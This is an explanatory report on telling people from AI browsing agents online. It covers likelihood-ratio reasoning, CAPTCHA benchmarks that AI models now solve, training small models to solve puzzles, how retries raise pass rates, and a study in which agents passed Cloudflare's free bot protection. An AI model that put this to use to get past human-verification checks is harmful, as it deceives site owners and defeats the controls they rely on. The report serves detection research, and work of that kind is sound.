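# Telling humans from AI agents online: why behavioural signals fail, and what that means for fraud and bot detection

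## How websites tell people from programs

Bot detection means deciding, from the data that reaches a web server, whether a visitor is a person or a program. A bot is a program that acts on a website or platform without a person performing each action. Search engines use bots to index pages, and thieves use them for credential stuffing, which means trying stolen username and password pairs on a site in bulk. Site owners have tried to tell bots from people since the 1990s, because free accounts, ticket sales, comment sections and advertising are all meant for people.

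An AI agent is a newer kind of bot, in which a language model reads pages or messages, decides what to do and does it. A browsing agent is an AI agent that works through a web browser. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes the usual loop. The agent's software sends the model the current state of the page as underlying code, a screenshot or both. The model replies with a command, such as to click, scroll or enter text. A browser-control program carries out the command, and the loop repeats with the changed page. The browser is normally a real one, and if the agent runs on its user's own computer, its traffic comes from that user's home connection, so several of the clues that used to expose bots are missing.

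Detectors look for what remains, either in a single request or across a session, meaning one visitor's continuous series of actions on a site.

### Four kinds of evidence

Every visit to a website produces network data. A browser has to reveal an IP address to fetch a page, and it usually opens an encrypted connection in a way that varies slightly between pieces of software. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives the example of a server that blocks an address making ten times as many requests as the others. (Cloudflare sells bot detection and says it handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web.) But many people can share one address. A VPN, for instance, routes its customers' traffic through shared addresses, so a server that allows each visitor ten requests a second might have to allow such an address a hundred.

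A browser fingerprint is the set of properties that a browser reveals about itself and its device, such as version, screen size and fonts. Contradictions between these properties are often useful for detecting bots, such as when a browser reports itself as a phone but has a desktop computer's fonts. *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers sent traffic from 20 commercial bot services to a test site. The bots evaded detection 45–53% of the time. A check for inconsistent fingerprints cut that evasion by 45–48%, but still missed about half of the bots that had been getting through.

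Automation artefacts are traces left by the software that drives the browser, not by the agent's own decisions. The most obvious is the browser property navigator.webdriver, which is set to "true" when a program controls the browser. Gundelach and colleagues sent automated browsers to the 10,000 most popular websites and logged which properties the scripts on each page looked up. Of the 7,944 sites that yielded data, 34% looked up navigator.webdriver, and 46% looked for at least one property whose only use is to reveal automation. Some scripts still searched for long-discontinued automation tools.

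Sites often blocked the crawlers on cruder evidence. About 15% of sites turned away Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Google Chrome, when it ran in "headless" mode, without a visible window. About 7% turned away each of the three other set-ups. Headless Chromium is identified by name in its headers, the lines of description sent with each request. When the researchers gave it an ordinary browser's headers and retried the sites that had refused only this set-up, 590 of the 784 that responded let it in. Three quarters of the extra blocking had therefore depended on headers that identified the bot. The crawlers loaded home pages and did nothing there, so the study did little to test the fourth kind of evidence.

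The fourth kind is the behavioural signal, which is evidence from how a visitor or account acts. It includes mouse movement, typing rhythm, scrolling, posting times, the order of steps and the style of a conversation. Some of this evidence is output, the answer a visitor gives, such as the solution to a puzzle. The rest is process, the sequence of actions and timings that led to the answer, such as the path of the mouse. A program can produce the right output through a process clearly unlike a person's. A website's owner can also inspect addresses and fingerprints, but somebody chatting to a stranger on a dating app has only the stranger's behaviour to go on.

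### From puzzles to monitoring

The best-known test of behaviour is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for programs. According to *User Friendly Line CAPTCHAs* (2014), the cryptographer Moni Naor described the idea in 1996, and researchers at AltaVista, an early search engine, had a working system in 1997. Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford introduced the name in 2000. In 2003 they published a formal account that based the puzzle's security on unsolved problems in artificial intelligence, such as reading distorted text.

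That account explicitly assumed, as *Foundations, Properties, and Security Applications of Puzzles* (2019) describes it, that no attacker's program can solve the underlying problem more accurately than the best programs known to the field, and that those programs still fail on a fair share of puzzles even when everyone knows how the puzzles are made. Von Ahn and colleagues saw a benefit whether the puzzle held or a program broke it, because breaking it would mean solving a useful problem in AI. Much of that progress has now happened, and AI agents solve many of the puzzles in use.

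Puzzles also annoyed people, and making them harder for programs made them harder for everyone. In the late 2010s site owners began to replace them with invisible risk scoring. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, released in 2018, shows no puzzle. It gives the site owner a score for each visit, and the owner decides what to do about bad scores. Turnstile, Cloudflare's replacement for the CAPTCHA, varies the amount of checking with the apparent risk. It runs nearly 3 billion times a day, according to Elmore and Wolters in *Introducing Precursor*. Gundelach and colleagues found Turnstile's script on 794 of the 10,000 most popular sites and reCAPTCHA on 398. Turnstile's was the sixth most common third-party script they found.

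Most of these checks happen at particular moments, such as login, sign-up and checkout. A bot that passes one may then be able to use the rest of the site unchecked. In 2026 Cloudflare began to offer monitoring of the whole session.

### Why behaviour was ever evidence

People move a mouse unevenly without trying. Elmore and Wolters, who work on Cloudflare's detection products, point to the physical causes: the hand swings in an arc because the wrist pivots, it trembles slightly, and there is a delay between seeing a checkbox and clicking it. A simple bot moves its pointer in straight lines or mathematically perfect curves. Its programmer can add random noise, but human movement is not random noise, and a convincing imitation has to stay convincing from one page to the next. A program can in principle do this, but for someone running a bot at scale it was a lot of work for little gain. Websites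 relied on that difficulty when they inferred that a visitor who moved like a person was a person.

Statisticians measure the strength of such an inference with a likelihood ratio:

P(signal | human) / P(signal | bot)

A signal's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the signal if the visitor is a person, divided by the probability of seeing it if the visitor is a bot. Multiplying the initial odds that a visitor is human by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the signal. If 95% of people solve a certain puzzle and only 5% of bots do, the ratio is 19, so a visitor who began at even odds is 19 times as likely to be a person as a bot after solving it. If bots improve until 90% of them solve it, the ratio falls to about 1.06, and solving it raises the same visitor's chance of being human only from 50% to about 51%. People can solve the puzzle as well as before, but solving it is now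 almost no evidence that a visitor is human. In this report, a signal has collapsed when its likelihood ratio comes close to 1.

The ratio depends on which bots visit. Typing rhythm might be useless for detecting agents built to imitate it but very useful for detecting agents whose makers never thought of it. The ratio can also fall below 1. If bots solved a puzzle more reliably than people, a correct answer would be slight evidence that the visitor was a bot. Weak signals can together provide strong evidence if they are independent. Three independent signals with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 27. But the signals may not be independent, since an agent good enough to fake one may well fake the other two.

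### What a weaker signal costs

A detector combines its evidence into a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off. Cloudflare's *Glossary* defines a bot score from 1 to 99, in which 1 to 29 means "likely automated" and 30 to 99 means "likely human". Raising the cut-off on this scale catches more bots but also mistakes more people for bots.

Three measures describe a detector's performance. Recall is the share of bots that it catches. Precision is the share of flagged visitors that are bots. A false positive is a person wrongly flagged as a bot, and the false positive rate is the share of people this happens to.

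Suppose a site has 1,000,000 sessions, and 2% of them, or 20,000, are bots. A detector with 90% recall catches 18,000 of the bots. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,800 of the 980,000 human sessions. Its precision is then about 65%, so roughly one in three flagged sessions is human. Because human sessions far outnumber bot sessions, even a small false positive rate produces many false positives.

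Then the bots get better at acting human. The site owner can keep recall at 90% only by moving the cut-off, which raises the false positive rate to 10%. The detector still catches 18,000 bots, but it also flags 98,000 people, and precision drops to about 16%. The table also shows both detectors on a site where half the sessions are bots.

| Bots among 1,000,000 sessions | False positive rate | Bots caught | People flagged | Precision |
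|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| 2% | 10% | 18,000 | 98,000 | 16% |
| 50% | 1% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 50% | 10% | 450,000 | 50,000 | 90% |

When a signal weakens, the owner can leave the cut-off alone and let more bots through, or tighten it so that no more bots get through than before, which subjects more people to extra checks, refused payments and locked accounts. Those people are unlikely to be a random sample. Cloudflare mentions people who use screen readers and employees whose companies route their browsing through a proxy among the visitors whose traffic no longer matches what websites used to expect from a human.

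Researchers often summarise a detector with a single number, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen bot as more bot-like than a randomly chosen person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The AUC has the advantage of not depending on the cut-off or on how common bots are, but for the same reason it can hide how many people a detector wrongly flags. If the scores of people and of bots both follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of people has an AUC of about 0.995. One that catches the same share of bots but wrongly flags ten times as many people still has an AUC of about 0.965.

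### How much of the traffic is bots?

Precision depends heavily on the share of visitors that are bots, but the most widely quoted figure is the share of requests that bots make. On June 3, 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bot traffic had passed human traffic online for the first time. IBM's *The web's top user?* cites Cloudflare's public tracker, which that month showed bots making 57.6% of requests and people 42.4%. The live figure varies slightly, and SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) gave the bot share as 57.4% on June 4.

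The tracker on Cloudflare's *Traffic Worldwide* page counts requests for web pages, not visitors. A request is one message to a server for one thing. If 98 people load ten pages each and two bots load 665 pages each, the bots make up 2% of the visitors but 57.6% of the requests. That 2% and Cloudflare's headline figure could therefore both be true of the same site. Sandi Besen of IBM Research gives the example of a research agent, which may run about 20 searches to answer one person's question. Someone who spends the evening watching films in an app, meanwhile, may not request any web pages.

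Not all of these bots are AI agents, despite SiliconANGLE's headline. The count also includes search engine crawlers, price scrapers and programs that collect text for training language models. In June 2026, 52% of the requests from crawlers that Cloudflare could sort by purpose were for AI training, according to its *Content Independence Day, one year on*. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, cites figures from the security firm HUMAN in which training crawlers made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic. Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown by 7,851% in a year, though growth that fast usually starts from a small base. Agent traffic was still growing at the end of September, when Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) described agents as the fastest-growing part of automated traffic.

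Other companies report different figures. Osmonbekov reports that the French firm Thales puts the bot share at 53% and dates the crossover to 2023. No company sees the whole web, and there is no standard way to measure bot traffic. Cloudflare's figure also depends on the accuracy of its own bot detection. According to Cloudflare's *Bot classes*, the tracker counts traffic as bot traffic if its bot score is under 30, so agents that pass for people are counted as human and people the detector misjudges are counted as bots. The figure becomes less reliable as a count of agents as they get better at imitating people.

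### Human, responsible, harmful

Much of the confusion about bots comes from treating three questions as one: whether a visitor is human, who is responsible for it, and whether it is doing harm. For a long time, a rough answer to the first question was enough for all three, because most people were harmless and most undeclared bots were harmful.

Whether a visitor is human and whether it is doing harm are separate questions. A worker whom a fraud ring pays to solve CAPTCHAs all day is human and is doing harm. A shopping agent that a customer sends to buy shoes is a program, but the customer is responsible for it and the shop presumably wants the sale. Cloudflare uses the terms "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans". A single visit can also involve both a person and a program. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, describe sessions in which a person browses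 a store and then hands the checkout to an assistant.

Agents have made responsibility harder to trace. A crawler belongs to a company that a site owner can complain to or block, but an agent may be made by one company and act on someone else's instructions. Lee noted this change in *The age of agents* when arguing that agents blur the line between benign and malicious bots. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that the intermediary is visible to the server but the user behind it is not.

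A crawler can honestly identify who runs it and still do harm, for example by overloading a small site. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) therefore introduced ongoing checks on bots the company had already verified. These include whether the bots obey robots.txt, the file in which a site owner states what crawlers may fetch, and whether they slow down when a server replies that it has had too many requests.

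Cloudflare concludes from this that site owners should focus on visitors' conduct rather than on "bots vs. humans". That seems right for a shop or a news site, but Cloudflare sells tools for judging conduct and so benefits from the conclusion, which does not apply in every case. A survey researcher needs answers from people, so even a well-behaved program that identifies itself ruins the data if it fills in the questionnaire. People arguing on a forum want to know whether anyone holds the opinions they are reading. A romance scam run by a language model works because the victim believes there is a person at the other end.

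## CAPTCHA puzzles that AI agents now solve

In the spring of 2025, people were still much better than AI agents at many puzzles. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 225 puzzles of 20 types, such as adding up dice, tracing a path and clicking icons in a given order. It leaves out distorted text because simple programs could already read it. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best AI agent, using OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%, and agents using eight other models solved between 5% and 25%. None of the nine agents solved any of the slider puzzles.

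Even with that gap, a correct answer was only moderate evidence that a visitor was human. Against the o3 agent, the likelihood ratio was 93.3/40.0, or about 2.3, so solving one puzzle raised the probability that a visitor was human from 50% to 70%.

Two months later, an agent apparently passed a check that contained no puzzle. PC Gamer's *'This step is necessary to prove I'm not a bot'* described a Reddit user whose ChatGPT agent, a browsing agent that OpenAI had just launched, had "reportedly" passed a Cloudflare verification. Futurism quoted the agent's running commentary, in which it said it would click the "Verify you are human" checkbox, then reported success and moved on to the next button. However, the OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025), an entry with AI-written summaries in a database of AI incidents, notes that the story rests on screenshots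 that nobody had independently verified, and lists one article that describes failed attempts to reproduce it. If the screenshots are genuine, they show that the background checks behind a checkbox let one agent through on one site, but not whether the agent could have solved a puzzle.

### Ordinary puzzles in 2026

By 2026 the best AI models could solve most of the familiar kinds of CAPTCHA. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved every distorted-text puzzle, as did three other models. It also solved 98% of the slider puzzles and 98% of the puzzles that ask for all the images in a category. It averaged 90.0% over the ten kinds and did worst on clicking icons in order, at 55.5%. The next best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 73.8%.

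Small models, which anyone can download and run cheaply, can also learn to solve these puzzles. Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents*, trained open models on seven conventional kinds of puzzle and raised the success rate of the larger models from roughly 30% to over 80%. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CaptchaArena*, trained a model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on 20 kinds. Its score rose from 11.4% to 70.5%, slightly above all three commercial models they tested. The untrained model had usually failed because it never pressed the submit button, and fixing this accounted for much of the gain. *CaptchaMind* (2026) reports that its trained solver passed 71.0% of a set of real-world puzzles.

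Conventional puzzles can therefore fairly be called "largely solved", but only for strong or specially trained models. *CaptchaAgent* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored only 46.8% on the *Open CaptchaWorld* puzzles, which was still more than 20 points above its score with ordinary agent software. In tests by Song and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6's score dropped from 90.0% to 79.2% when irrelevant and misleading content surrounded the puzzle, and to 62.0% on harder variants of five kinds.

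Scores fell furthest when the test also checked how the agent reached its answer. On the eight kinds of puzzle that allowed this check, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer 88.0% of the time, but passed only 23.8% of the time when its clicks and drags also had to fit the expected way of solving the puzzle. The best model under this rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 45.0% of the time. The drop is plausible because people and agents click through a CAPTCHA differently. But the main results include no human score, and the rule would be much less useful than these figures suggest if it also rejected many people.

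### Puzzles designed against agents

One response is to invent puzzles that current models can't do. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) first showed in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* that models could solve older puzzles. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved every puzzle that asked for a particular animal, and leading models solved 80–90% of "Bingo" puzzles, in which the visitor swaps two tiles to complete a line. The team then designed 27 new kinds of puzzle, including jigsaws and puzzles with moving shapes, shadows and folded boxes. People solved 98.8% of the new puzzles, while GPT-5.2, the best of six models, solved 5.9%.

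That gives a likelihood ratio of about 17, far better than any of the older puzzles offer. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers selected the puzzles. They tested each candidate kind on Gemini 3 Flash and kept it only if the model solved less than 30% of a pilot set and people solved more than 90%. This is a sensible way to design a CAPTCHA, but because the puzzles were chosen for being hard for a similar model, the 5.9% is weak evidence of how models do on visual puzzles in general.

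*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) objects more specifically that several of the new puzzles depend on animation or timed clicks, which screenshots can't convey. Most browsing agents see a page as a series of still images. If a shape is visible only while its dots are moving, a person sees it immediately, but an agent looking at one frame sees only dots. The agent may fail however well it reasons, and might pass once its software can handle video. These puzzles are a good barrier for websites in the meantime, but better agent software could suddenly remove it, even if the underlying model doesn't improve.

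The objection doesn't cover every failure, because agents also failed most of the puzzles that don't move. In one recorded failure on a jigsaw, the agent looked at the right area but clicked the submit button without dragging a piece. The software around the model also made some difference. On a subset of 135 puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5 solved between 0% and 4.4%, depending on which of three agent programs controlled the browser.

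### TuringSpace

Ding and colleagues tried to build a test to which their own objection would not apply. Published on November 20, 2026, *TuringSpace* has 125 kinds of puzzle, with no time limit and with everything the solver needs visible in still screenshots. They fall into five groups of 25:

- judging what is in front of, inside or visible from something else
- imagining an object after somebody rotates, folds or cuts it
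- moving and aligning objects, with the result visible after each move
- planning several moves ahead, for example to avoid blocking a path
- following a scene over time, by stepping through up to 16 frames one at a time

Each kind of puzzle is a program that can produce any number of instances. In the paper's notation:

x = G(z, M) = (s₀, q, C, a*)

The generator G takes a random number z and a pool M of images and 3D models, and produces an instance x, which consists of a starting page s₀, an instruction q, a checker C and a worked solution a*. The checker returns 1 if the final state of the page solves the puzzle and 0 otherwise. A new random number changes the objects, layout, viewpoint and answer, so a solver can't memorise answers.

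An AI coding tool wrote the programs, and each one had to pass three reviews. First, the researchers ran each program on 100 random numbers to confirm that every instance displayed properly and accepted its own solution, and that doing nothing or clicking at random almost never worked. Next, Claude Sonnet 5.5 played the puzzle once, and the researchers checked its attempt for shortcuts that needed no spatial understanding. Finally, two of the researchers played the puzzle.

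In the main test, every model attempted three instances of each puzzle, or 375 in total. Three of the researchers who had not helped build or review the puzzles provided the human scores. They took 33 seconds per puzzle on average.

| Solver | Solved at the first attempt | Puzzle kinds solved on all three instances |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | 45.6% |
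| Gemini 4 Argon | 57.9% | 32.0% |
| Kimi K3, the best downloadable model tested | 32.0% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training on the puzzles | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training on the puzzles | 33.1% | 12.8% |

Solving one of these puzzles is weak evidence of being human, even though people's solve rate is 20 percentage points higher than that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The likelihood ratio is 94.1/74.1, or about 1.27, so a correct solution raises an even chance of being human only to 56%. Failing is stronger evidence of being an AI agent, because GPT-6 Astra fails more than four times as often as people do. But the site can't turn away everyone who fails, because that would include about 6% of people.

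The gap may also be smaller than the table suggests, because the researchers ran the models at a medium setting for how much they reason before acting. On one instance of each puzzle, GPT-6 Astra solved 83.2% at its highest setting, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 29.6% at its lowest to 74.4% at its highest. However, the researchers told every model that it had permission to solve CAPTCHAs, and Gemini 4 Argon still refused a few. An ordinary consumer product might refuse more often, so the scores measure what a model can do when its operator wants it to solve them.

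The researchers attributed 57% of the three strongest models' remaining failures to misreading the picture, most often by misjudging depth. In one case, a model straightened a crooked photo, looked at the result, judged it level and submitted it three degrees off. No failure came from accidentally clicking in the wrong place.

The small Qwen model's result is probably the most worrying for puzzle designers. The researchers trained it on 55,000 solved examples from the same 125 programs used in the test, but with different random numbers and images. It went from almost complete failure to scoring slightly above Kimi K3, a model more than 250 times its size. Its score also rose from 56.4% to 73.6% on Chen and colleagues' conventional puzzles, which it had not trained on. However, a model that Chen's team had trained on conventional puzzles solved only 1.6% of *TuringSpace*. A new kind of puzzle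 can therefore defeat existing solvers for a while. But a website needs a generator to give every visitor a fresh puzzle, and anyone who can imitate that generator can produce unlimited training examples.

### What retries do to a pass rate

Sites usually let a visitor who fails try again, because people make mistakes too. If a solver passes with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of passing at least once in n tries is:

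1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

GPT-6 Astra fails 25.9% of the time, so its chance of failing three times in a row is 0.259³, or about 1.7%. It therefore passes at least once in three tries about 98% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for a person who passes 94.1% of single tries. With three tries allowed, the likelihood ratio is about 1.02, so a pass is almost no evidence that the user is human. Even GPT-5.2, which passes only 5.9% of the time on the *Next-Gen* puzzles, has a 17% chance of passing within three tries and a better than even chance within twelve.

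Independence is a strong assumption. A solver that always succeeded on 74.1% of puzzles and always failed on the rest would have the same average as GPT-6 Astra, but retrying would not help it, so its chance of success after three tries would still be 74.1%. Real solvers fall between this extreme and full independence. If GPT-6 Astra's results had been independent, it would have solved all three instances of about 41% of the puzzle kinds. It did so for 58.4%, so its successes and failures clustered on particular kinds.

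The published scores limit how much the clustering could matter. GPT-6 Astra solved 278 of the 375 puzzles it attempted, including all three instances of 73 puzzle kinds. The other 59 solved puzzles came from the remaining 52 kinds, with at most two from each, so it solved at least one puzzle in 30 or more of those kinds. Its chance of solving at least one of three puzzles of the same kind was therefore between 82% and 100%.

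Zhang and colleagues measured the effect directly by giving their trained model five tries at each puzzle. It passed 70.5% on a single try and 86.0% within five. If the tries had been independent, it would have passed 99.8% within five. Its failures were concentrated in a few kinds of puzzle, with four of the 20 kinds accounting for three-fifths of its shortfall against people.

How much protection this gives a website depends on what it shows after a failure. If the site shows another puzzle of the same kind, the solver faces the same weakness again. If the site picks a kind at random each time, the solver's chance on each try returns to its overall average, and GPT-6 Astra is back at 98%. Repeating the same kind is more secure, but it also holds up people who find that kind difficult.

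### Hired solvers and excluded people

Puzzles have never stopped someone who hires people to solve them. Commercial services have offered this since the 2000s, typically for less than a cent per simple puzzle. A bot sends the puzzle to a worker and submits the worker's answer. Because the worker is human, making puzzles harder for AI doesn't stop this, and the likelihood ratio is 1 even for a puzzle that no model can solve. A harder puzzle only raises the price. At 33 seconds each, a worker could solve about 100 *TuringSpace* puzzles an hour, so at a wage of $3 an hour each solution would cost around 3 cents. That might deter someone who wants a million free accounts, but not someone trying to get into one bank account.

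Liu and colleagues make a similar economic argument about AI solvers, but their own results undercut their conclusion that attacks would be ruinously expensive. They cite GPT-5.2, which cost $3,122 to run on their puzzles for a 5.9% pass rate. Gemini 3 Flash solved 3.2% for $6.50 in total, which is less than 50 cents per solved puzzle. Hired workers would still probably be cheaper, so for these puzzles the price of human labour is likely to set the price of getting past them.

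Harder puzzles also take legitimate visitors longer to solve, and some can't solve them at all. A blind visitor can't judge depth in a picture or follow moving dots. Someone with a tremor may struggle to drag an object precisely into place, and time limits are hardest on people who read or move slowly, including many older people. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may be a greater burden for disabled users, and suggest alternative formats and adjustable difficulty. But an alternative has to be about as hard for programs as the original, since a bot can select whichever version is easier to solve.

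We can learn very little about such visitors from the human pass rates in these studies. The 94.1% for *TuringSpace* comes from three of its own researchers, and the human score in *CaptchaArena*, also 94.1%, comes from two annotators. Even at that rate, if a site showed one puzzle to a million people, 59,000 would fail at the first attempt. If it required three correct answers in a row, to make the test harder for agents, about 167,000 would fail. GPT-6 Astra would fail more often, but a disproportionate share of the people who failed would have poor eyesight or unsteady hands.

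## Seven AI browsing agents compared with people on a test website

A website can also look for agents by observing how visitors use its ordinary pages, which requires no extra effort from people. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published what they believe is the first controlled test of this idea. They had seven browsing agents and 56 students do the same tasks on a website they had built, then trained a classifier called FP-Agent to tell the two groups apart. It did so almost perfectly, but the agents were not trying to pass as people, and the design of the test probably made the groups easier to distinguish.

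### The website and the tasks

The agents were OpenAI's Atlas browser and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and two open-source programs, Browser Use and Skyvern. ChatGPT Agent and Manus ran on remote servers, and the other five ran on the researchers' computers.

The first task was to book a flight through a long form with menus and a date picker. The second was to search a shop for keyboards, filter them by price and put three in the cart. The third was to read a forum thread and post a summary of it. Each agent made 1,000 runs, divided about equally among the tasks, and completed all three, usually within three minutes. The students did each task three times on their own computers.

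To identify each visitor reliably, the researchers gave each one a separate copy of the site at a random address, and the server refused all other requests. A script on the pages recorded the browser's fingerprint and every click, keystroke and scroll. The researchers turned the fingerprint into 418 features and summarised the actions in 50 more. The students' visits produced 546 records, although 56 students doing nine tasks each should have produced 504. The researchers don't explain the difference.

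FP-Agent uses XGBoost, a standard method that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The researchers trained it on 80% of the records and tested it on the other 20%. For each test record, it had to choose among eight classes: the seven agents and "human". They scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

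An F1 of 1 means no mistakes. When there are several classes, researchers often use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class.

FP-Agent scored 0.82 with browser features alone, 0.9994 with behaviour alone and 1.0000 with both. The test set had about 1,500 records, so 0.9994 corresponds to roughly one mistake.

### Pasted text and jumping pointers

Typing separated the agents from people most clearly. The averages below are in milliseconds.

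| Visitor | How it entered text | Gap between keys | Time each key stayed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Mostly typing | 120.4 | 97.5 |
| Skyvern | Typing, but only the last 20 characters of a long text | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Browser Use | Typing | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| Manus | Typing | 1.4 | 52.9 |
| Claude | Filling the field directly, or typing when told to | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pasting with Ctrl+V | – | 66.6 |
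| Comet | Pasting by a software command | – | 3.0 |
| Atlas | Pasting by a software command | – | – |

At Claude's speed, an agent could type several hundred characters a second. The agents also spaced their keystrokes far more evenly than people did. The standard deviation of the gap between keystrokes was 79 milliseconds for people and no more than one millisecond for any agent. People often pressed the next key before releasing the last. In the forum task, the researchers told the agents to type rather than paste, but only Claude changed its method.

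All seven agents moved the pointer to the target in a single jump and clicked, whereas people moved it along a continuous, curved path. When scrolling, Skyvern and Manus often jumped straight to the part of the page they needed, probably because they had located it by reading the page's code. Other agents scrolled in short bursts, as would be expected if they looked at a new screenshot after each one. People generally scrolled further, for longer and less regularly than the agents. But ChatGPT Agent scrolled even further and for longer than people did, so a rule that treated more scrolling as a sign of a human would have misclassified it.

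Deletions were less useful for telling people from agents because Manus and Skyvern pressed the delete key about as often as people did. People press it because they make typing mistakes. Manus pressed it before filling in a field, and Skyvern repeatedly typed text, deleted it and typed something equivalent.

Many of these differences come from the software that drives the browser and have little to do with the agent's decisions. Skyvern's published code enters all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once, then types the rest with a 10-millisecond gap between characters. Browser Use's code also sets its typing speed. A routine software update could therefore remove these differences, while a better AI model might not.

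### Why browser fingerprints did little

Fingerprints were a weaker signal because browsing agents run ordinary browsers. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude all ran in Chromium-based browsers on the same Mac laptop, where their fingerprints were identical. FP-Agent attributed this shared fingerprint to Atlas, which had produced it most often in the training data, so it misidentified many of the other two agents' runs.

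The other four agents had distinctive fingerprints. ChatGPT Agent reported a computer with 13 processor cores and only one font, Calibri. Even when it reported a Mac, it pasted with Ctrl+V instead of the Mac shortcut, Cmd+V. Manus reported no fonts at all. Skyvern reported a New York time zone and a larger screen than the laptop had. Comet differed from the other agents only in small details of its fonts.

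No student's fingerprint matched an agent's, but the students used their own computers and the agents did not. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that fingerprints could easily overlap in practice. If a student had installed Claude for Chrome on their laptop, the agent would presumably have shared the student's fingerprint. A website could then have told them apart only by their behaviour.

### The comparison with Cloudflare

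Wang and colleagues also put their site behind Cloudflare's free bot protection, turned on its two controls for AI bots and ran the agents again. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus. The other six completed their tasks, whereas FP-Agent could detect all seven.

Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it identified itself. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but Claude and Comet, which were running on the researchers' computers, kept working. ChatGPT Agent finished its tasks even though Cloudflare blocked some of OpenAI's requests.

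This is good evidence that site owners can't assume the free controls will stop browsing agents, but weak evidence about Cloudflare's products in general. According to Cloudflare's *Free*, the free plan detects "simple bots from cloud hosting providers and headless browsers", and an agent in an ordinary browser on somebody's laptop is neither. The researchers didn't test the more expensive plan, which also detects "many sophisticated bots" according to Cloudflare's *Business*, or the top product, which gives every request a bot score according to Cloudflare's *Get started with Bot Management for Enterprise*.

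FP-Agent also had a large advantage because it was trained on about 800 runs of each agent it was tested on. Cloudflare has to decide about visitors it may never have seen, and each customer it blocks by mistake harms its business. The comparison did not measure how many people either system would wrongly block on a real website.

Cloudflare has since changed some of its defaults. According to a newsletter from the web-agent company TinyFish, sites that join Cloudflare from September 15, 2026 block agents by default on pages with advertising. The stricter default only works against agents that Cloudflare can recognise.

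### How much the perfect score is worth

The test set contained only about 109 human records. Even when a detector makes no mistakes on n independent cases, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which is 2.8% for 109 records. On a site with a million sessions, 2% of them from bots, a 2.8% false positive rate would flag about 27,000 human sessions, more than the 20,000 bot sessions. The real uncertainty is greater because the records aren't independent. They come from at most 56 people, all undergraduates at one university.

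Records from the same students were probably also in both the training and test data. Wang and colleagues describe a plain 80–20 split and mention no step to keep each student's records together. With about nine records per student, a random split would put records from nearly every student on both sides. FP-Agent could then have recognised a student's computer without learning anything about people in general, since all the human visits produced only 57 distinct fingerprints. This makes the perfect score for the combined features hard to interpret.

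The problem probably matters less for behaviour. A pointer that crosses the page is so different from one that jumps that FP-Agent would hardly need data on the individual student to tell them apart. But the students may have included few people who would look like agents. Phone users leave no pointer path because they tap the screen. People who navigate by keyboard, including many blind people, leave none either. A password manager fills in a field without typing. A website that relied on FP-Agent's signals would need to allow for all these visitors.

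The researchers did check whether their results depended on the task, by training FP-Agent on two tasks and testing it on the third.

| Features | All tasks in training | Forum left out | Shopping left out | Flights left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Behaviour and browser | 1.000 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

FP-Agent was much less accurate on a task left out of its training when it used behaviour alone. The published scores are averages over all eight classes, so they don't show whether it mostly mistook one agent for another while still identifying people correctly. Adding browser features restored most of the accuracy, but the left-out task was run on the same computers as the training data, so FP-Agent may again have been identifying the computers.

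FP-Agent needed about three minutes of activity to reach its full accuracy using behaviour alone, and most agents had finished their task by then. When it also used browser features, it needed about one minute.

The researchers fixed the versions of Browser Use and Skyvern, but they could not stop the companies behind the other five agents from updating them. ChatGPT Agent's fingerprint changed during the experiment. FP-Agent has no class for unfamiliar agents, so it must classify each one as either human or one of the seven. Wang and colleagues did not test how often it would misclassify unfamiliar agents as human, or how it would handle agents that deliberately imitate people, which are much harder to detect.

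### Recognising the model behind the browser

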